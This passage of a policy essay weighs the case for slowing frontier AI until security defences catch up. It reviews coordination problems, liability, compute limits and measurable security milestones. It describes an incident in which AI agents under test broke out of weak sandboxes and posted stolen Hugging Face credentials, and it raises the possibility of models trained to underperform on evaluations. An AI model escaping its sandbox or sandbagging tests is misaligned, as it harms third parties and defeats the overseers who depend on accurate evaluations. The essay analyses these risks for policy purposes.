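Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind: better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing. Only the first is clearly about hardening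 security, so a slowdown could achieve most of what Amodei wants and still leave model weights as easy to steal as before.

Fist and Khan want policy to steer the resources that a slowdown frees. Companies would move people and computing power out of the riskiest automated research and into practical uses of AI, safer models and defensive work such as patching open-source code. Fist and Khan argue that innovation as a whole need not slow down.

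Companies may not slow capability growth voluntarily. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue says competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

DePue's remark supports two conclusions. If competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage, a law that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage, and DePue has made a good case for regulation. But if leaders care about speed this much, they will keep voluntary pauses short and use the time for whatever research the pause still allows. These conclusions can both be true, and they suggest that a voluntary pause is worth little unless someone outside the company checks what its staff and computers are doing during it.

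The record of voluntary promises is poor. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and quoted their companies' pledges to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge. OpenAI had just decided that Astra might be at its Critical level and restricted work on it, but still intended to release it. Meta pledged in 2025 to stop if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, but unless someone else makes that assessment, Meta decides whether those conditions are met.

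Another objection to the third premise is that defenders need stronger models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded to the break-in by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company had used AI to detect the intruder and reconstruct the attack. Criminals and hostile states won't stop using the models they have, so a slowdown might hold back only the defenders who obey it.

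This objection is strong, but it applies more to delayed releases than to delayed training. During a pause in training, defenders can still use every existing model. When a company withholds a finished model, its own agents may keep using it while outside defenders cannot. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk suggested roughly that research is unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the July incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally.

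The case for delay also depends on what the stronger models do better. Open-source maintainers already have a queue of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing, and a model that finds more flaws would lengthen it. Delaying a model that writes fixes maintainers can trust would leave those flaws unpatched for longer.

### Whether rivals would wait

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. He did see room for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could gain a few years' lead by denying autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them,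 and use some of that time to build more carefully.

By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, citing faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. Both reasons concern danger, and neither directly addresses his January argument that rivals would not stop. His plan for China is largely unchanged since January. It still centres on chip controls, but now also includes protection against model theft and distillation. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He has moved from supporting a slight moderation to supporting a larger one, but the obstacle of rivals who would not stop remains.

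There is some evidence that American companies have become more willing to slow down together. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, says the Hugging Face attack made agreements between US laboratories more viable. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman backed Amodei shortly after the essay appeared and put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027, citing safety concerns. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but does not name Zuckerberg as a supporter. That doesn't prove he is opposed, but an agreement without Meta would leave out a company with the money to catch up.

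The US government is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times also criticised the proposal, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. But the Trump administration accepts some of what a slowdown would need. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and with an accord that encourages companies to bring in outside evaluators.

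Even willing governments would struggle to check on each other. In June, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic as pessimistic because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead, and earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China.

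If the leaders halved their speed while everyone else continued as before, the followers would gain half a month on them every month. AISI puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so they would catch up in roughly 8 to 14 months. But at half speed, the leaders would need two years to gain the one extra year that Amodei hopes for.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because followers' progress depends partly on the leaders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and steal. The size of this effect is unknown. The possibility of theft also makes hardening more urgent, because a lead is worth much less if a rival can copy the leader's weights.

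The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the situation is now so dangerous that a laboratory would do better to stop even if no others did, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. He therefore doesn't see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does. Zvi doesn't agree yet, though he says he has become much less sure. Irving's argument requires a very high estimate of the danger, well above what the 2026 incidents establish by themselves.

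The fourth premise is plausible for a slowdown of a few months, but it is the weakest of the four for one that lasts years. Some supporters want a milder slowdown than the word suggests. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed an open letter on pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate that is "still much faster than even today's rate".

### Options between full speed and a general pause

The proposals differ in what they slow down, and several would have made little difference to the July break-in.

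| Option | Example | Likely effect on the July break-in | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internal use | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Small, because the agents were taking a test | Call research "testing" |
| Early access for defenders | Software makers get a new model 30 days early | Possibly useful, if JFrog had found the flaws in its package store first | Release a patch that few users install |
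| Security milestones | No larger training run until defences pass a test | Large, if the test covered the sandboxes | Choose an easy test |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm caused by carelessness | Indirect | Leave no evidence of who did it |
| Coordinated slowing | Companies limit the computing power they use for research | Small, because the sandboxes would have been just as weak | Have another company do the work |

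**Limits on internal use.** AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only once perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. This gives people time to discover a hidden flaw before the model can pass it on. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, such a model would handle tasks about a quarter as long as the newest one could. With Amodei's maximum wait of 90 days, it would handle tasks about two-thirds as long. The doubling rate is for hacking tasks, so it is only a rough guide to research ability. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, so the rule might not have applied to the July agents, which were being tested.

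**Early access for defenders** is the least controversial option because it doesn't require anyone to stop training. Fist and Khan cite Project Glasswing and a US government programme that gives defenders 30 days of early access. Serious flaws found through Glasswing took two weeks on average to patch, so 30 days is enough for some fixes but not for a long queue of them. Early access also doesn't protect against the developer's own agents.

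Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Amodei agrees that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with a safety law should not shield them. He doesn't think liability is enough on its own. Zvi agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Liability is particularly weak here because victims can't sue over a compromise they never discover or can't trace. Hugging Face, for example, identified its attacker only with OpenAI's help. If victims trace one compromise in four and a company pays only for those, it covers a quarter of the damage it causes. Courts would have to award four times the damage to give it the right incentive, and even then no award could cover a loss larger than the company is worth.

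AI Futures Project describes a coordinated slowdown in which companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Publication removes most of the reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because rivals would get the results free. A company could still have an outside firm generate training data and sell it back, so the proposal bans such purchases. Requiring companies to use all their computing power for customers would amount to a pause, though they could stockpile data before it began.

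The split in computing power supports research but does less for hardening, which depends more on engineers, buildings and new hardware. Monitoring is an exception because it uses a lot of computing power. American companies may also need legal permission to coordinate. Hammond proposes an industry consortium that could share security practices and enforce delays under a narrow exemption from competition law.

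**Security milestones** are the closest match to the four-premise argument, because the delay ends when the defences are ready. For example, Clymer and colleagues propose that certain protections should be in place by the time a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They intend this as a shared reference point, not an automatic trigger.

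The AI Futures Project would ideally replace separate milestones with a limit on total risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *n* months is 0.99^(3*n*), or 58% after 18 months and 34% after three years. Total risk under a fixed monthly limit grows the longer development takes, so regulators would have to lower the limit as they slowed development. No assessor can currently measure this risk to within one percentage point. Testers can observe whether a company passes a security milestone, although the milestone covers less of the risk.

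### What "caught up" could mean

Defences should count as having caught up when defenders would probably stop an intruder using the next model before it did irreversible harm. Requiring that no flaws remain wouldn't work, because nobody could ever show that. Stopping today's models isn't enough either, because if a training run takes six months, the next model may handle hacking tasks 2.4 times as long as today's can. Nobody can test against a model that doesn't exist yet, so testers should give today's best model some advantages, such as a staff login and a plan of the network.

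Here are four conditions that outsiders could measure. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Condition | Possible pass mark | How a company could game it | Why nobody might ever meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop a planted intruder | Staff stop at least 90% within two hours | Warn staff, or plant intruders that make a lot of noise | Faster models keep shortening the time available |
| Independent attack exercise | In 30 days, attackers reach no weights, signing keys or protected logs | Exclude the weakest systems, or repeat the exercise until it goes well | With enough time and money, attackers can get into almost any network |
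| Recovery from hidden changes | A rebuild removes all 20 changes that evaluators planted | Rehearse on a small, tidy copy | Research systems change every day |
| Patching | 90% of users install serious fixes within four months | Rate fewer flaws as serious, or stop looking | Better models keep finding more flaws |

The two-hour limit is based on the speed of recent attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours, down from 42.6 for its predecessor. Another proportional improvement of that size would bring the median below six hours, so a two-hour limit leaves some margin. A two-hour response would still have been too slow at Hugging Face, where stolen production credentials were on the agents' message board within 26 minutes. The limit should cover the time until staff have shut the intruder out. An alert alone should not count, because OpenAI's responders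 would then have met the standard on 27 June.

Showing that a company stops at least 90% of intruders takes many tests. A company that stops only 90% has a 4.7% chance of stopping 29 in a row (0.9²⁹), so 29 straight successes are reasonable evidence that a company does better. But a company that stops 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). A more lenient test would wrongly fail fewer companies but wrongly pass more. Running more tests reduces both errors, but each test takes up the time of the people who run the defences.

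An attack exercise is more realistic but also easier to manipulate. If a company has a 20% chance of passing and may try ten times in private, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once. Evaluators should register each exercise in advance and publish every result. They should also choose the attacking model themselves, since a company could supply one it had trained to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skill. The exercise also needs a fixed budget, because one that continues until the attackers find nothing may never end. OpenAI's own attacking agents found new flaws in its repaired systems in September.

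The recovery test is the best suited to undetected compromise because it doesn't require the owner to notice anything. Evaluators secretly plant accounts, keys, altered packages and a few poisoned training examples, and the company then rebuilds its systems and retrains a small model from trusted sources. OpenAI's first clean-up in July would have failed such a test if the planted changes had included the anonymous access that the clean-up left switched on. The test is also useful in practice because a company that can rebuild quickly can do so on suspicion alone.

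Patching rates are a poor condition for allowing any single company to continue training. They depend on millions of users, and a developer shouldn't have to stop because people outside its control ignore their updates. The rates would work better as a statistic that a government publishes every year.

Evaluators also need enough access to run these tests. Zvi reports that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. A test with a planted intruder is harder to game than a report, provided the company doesn't choose the intruder or the date.

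A law that used these conditions would need a rule for what happens when nobody passes. It could allow training runs no larger than the last approved one and require the regulator to review the tests in public every year. That would prevent a test that proved impossible to pass from becoming a permanent ban that nobody had decided on.
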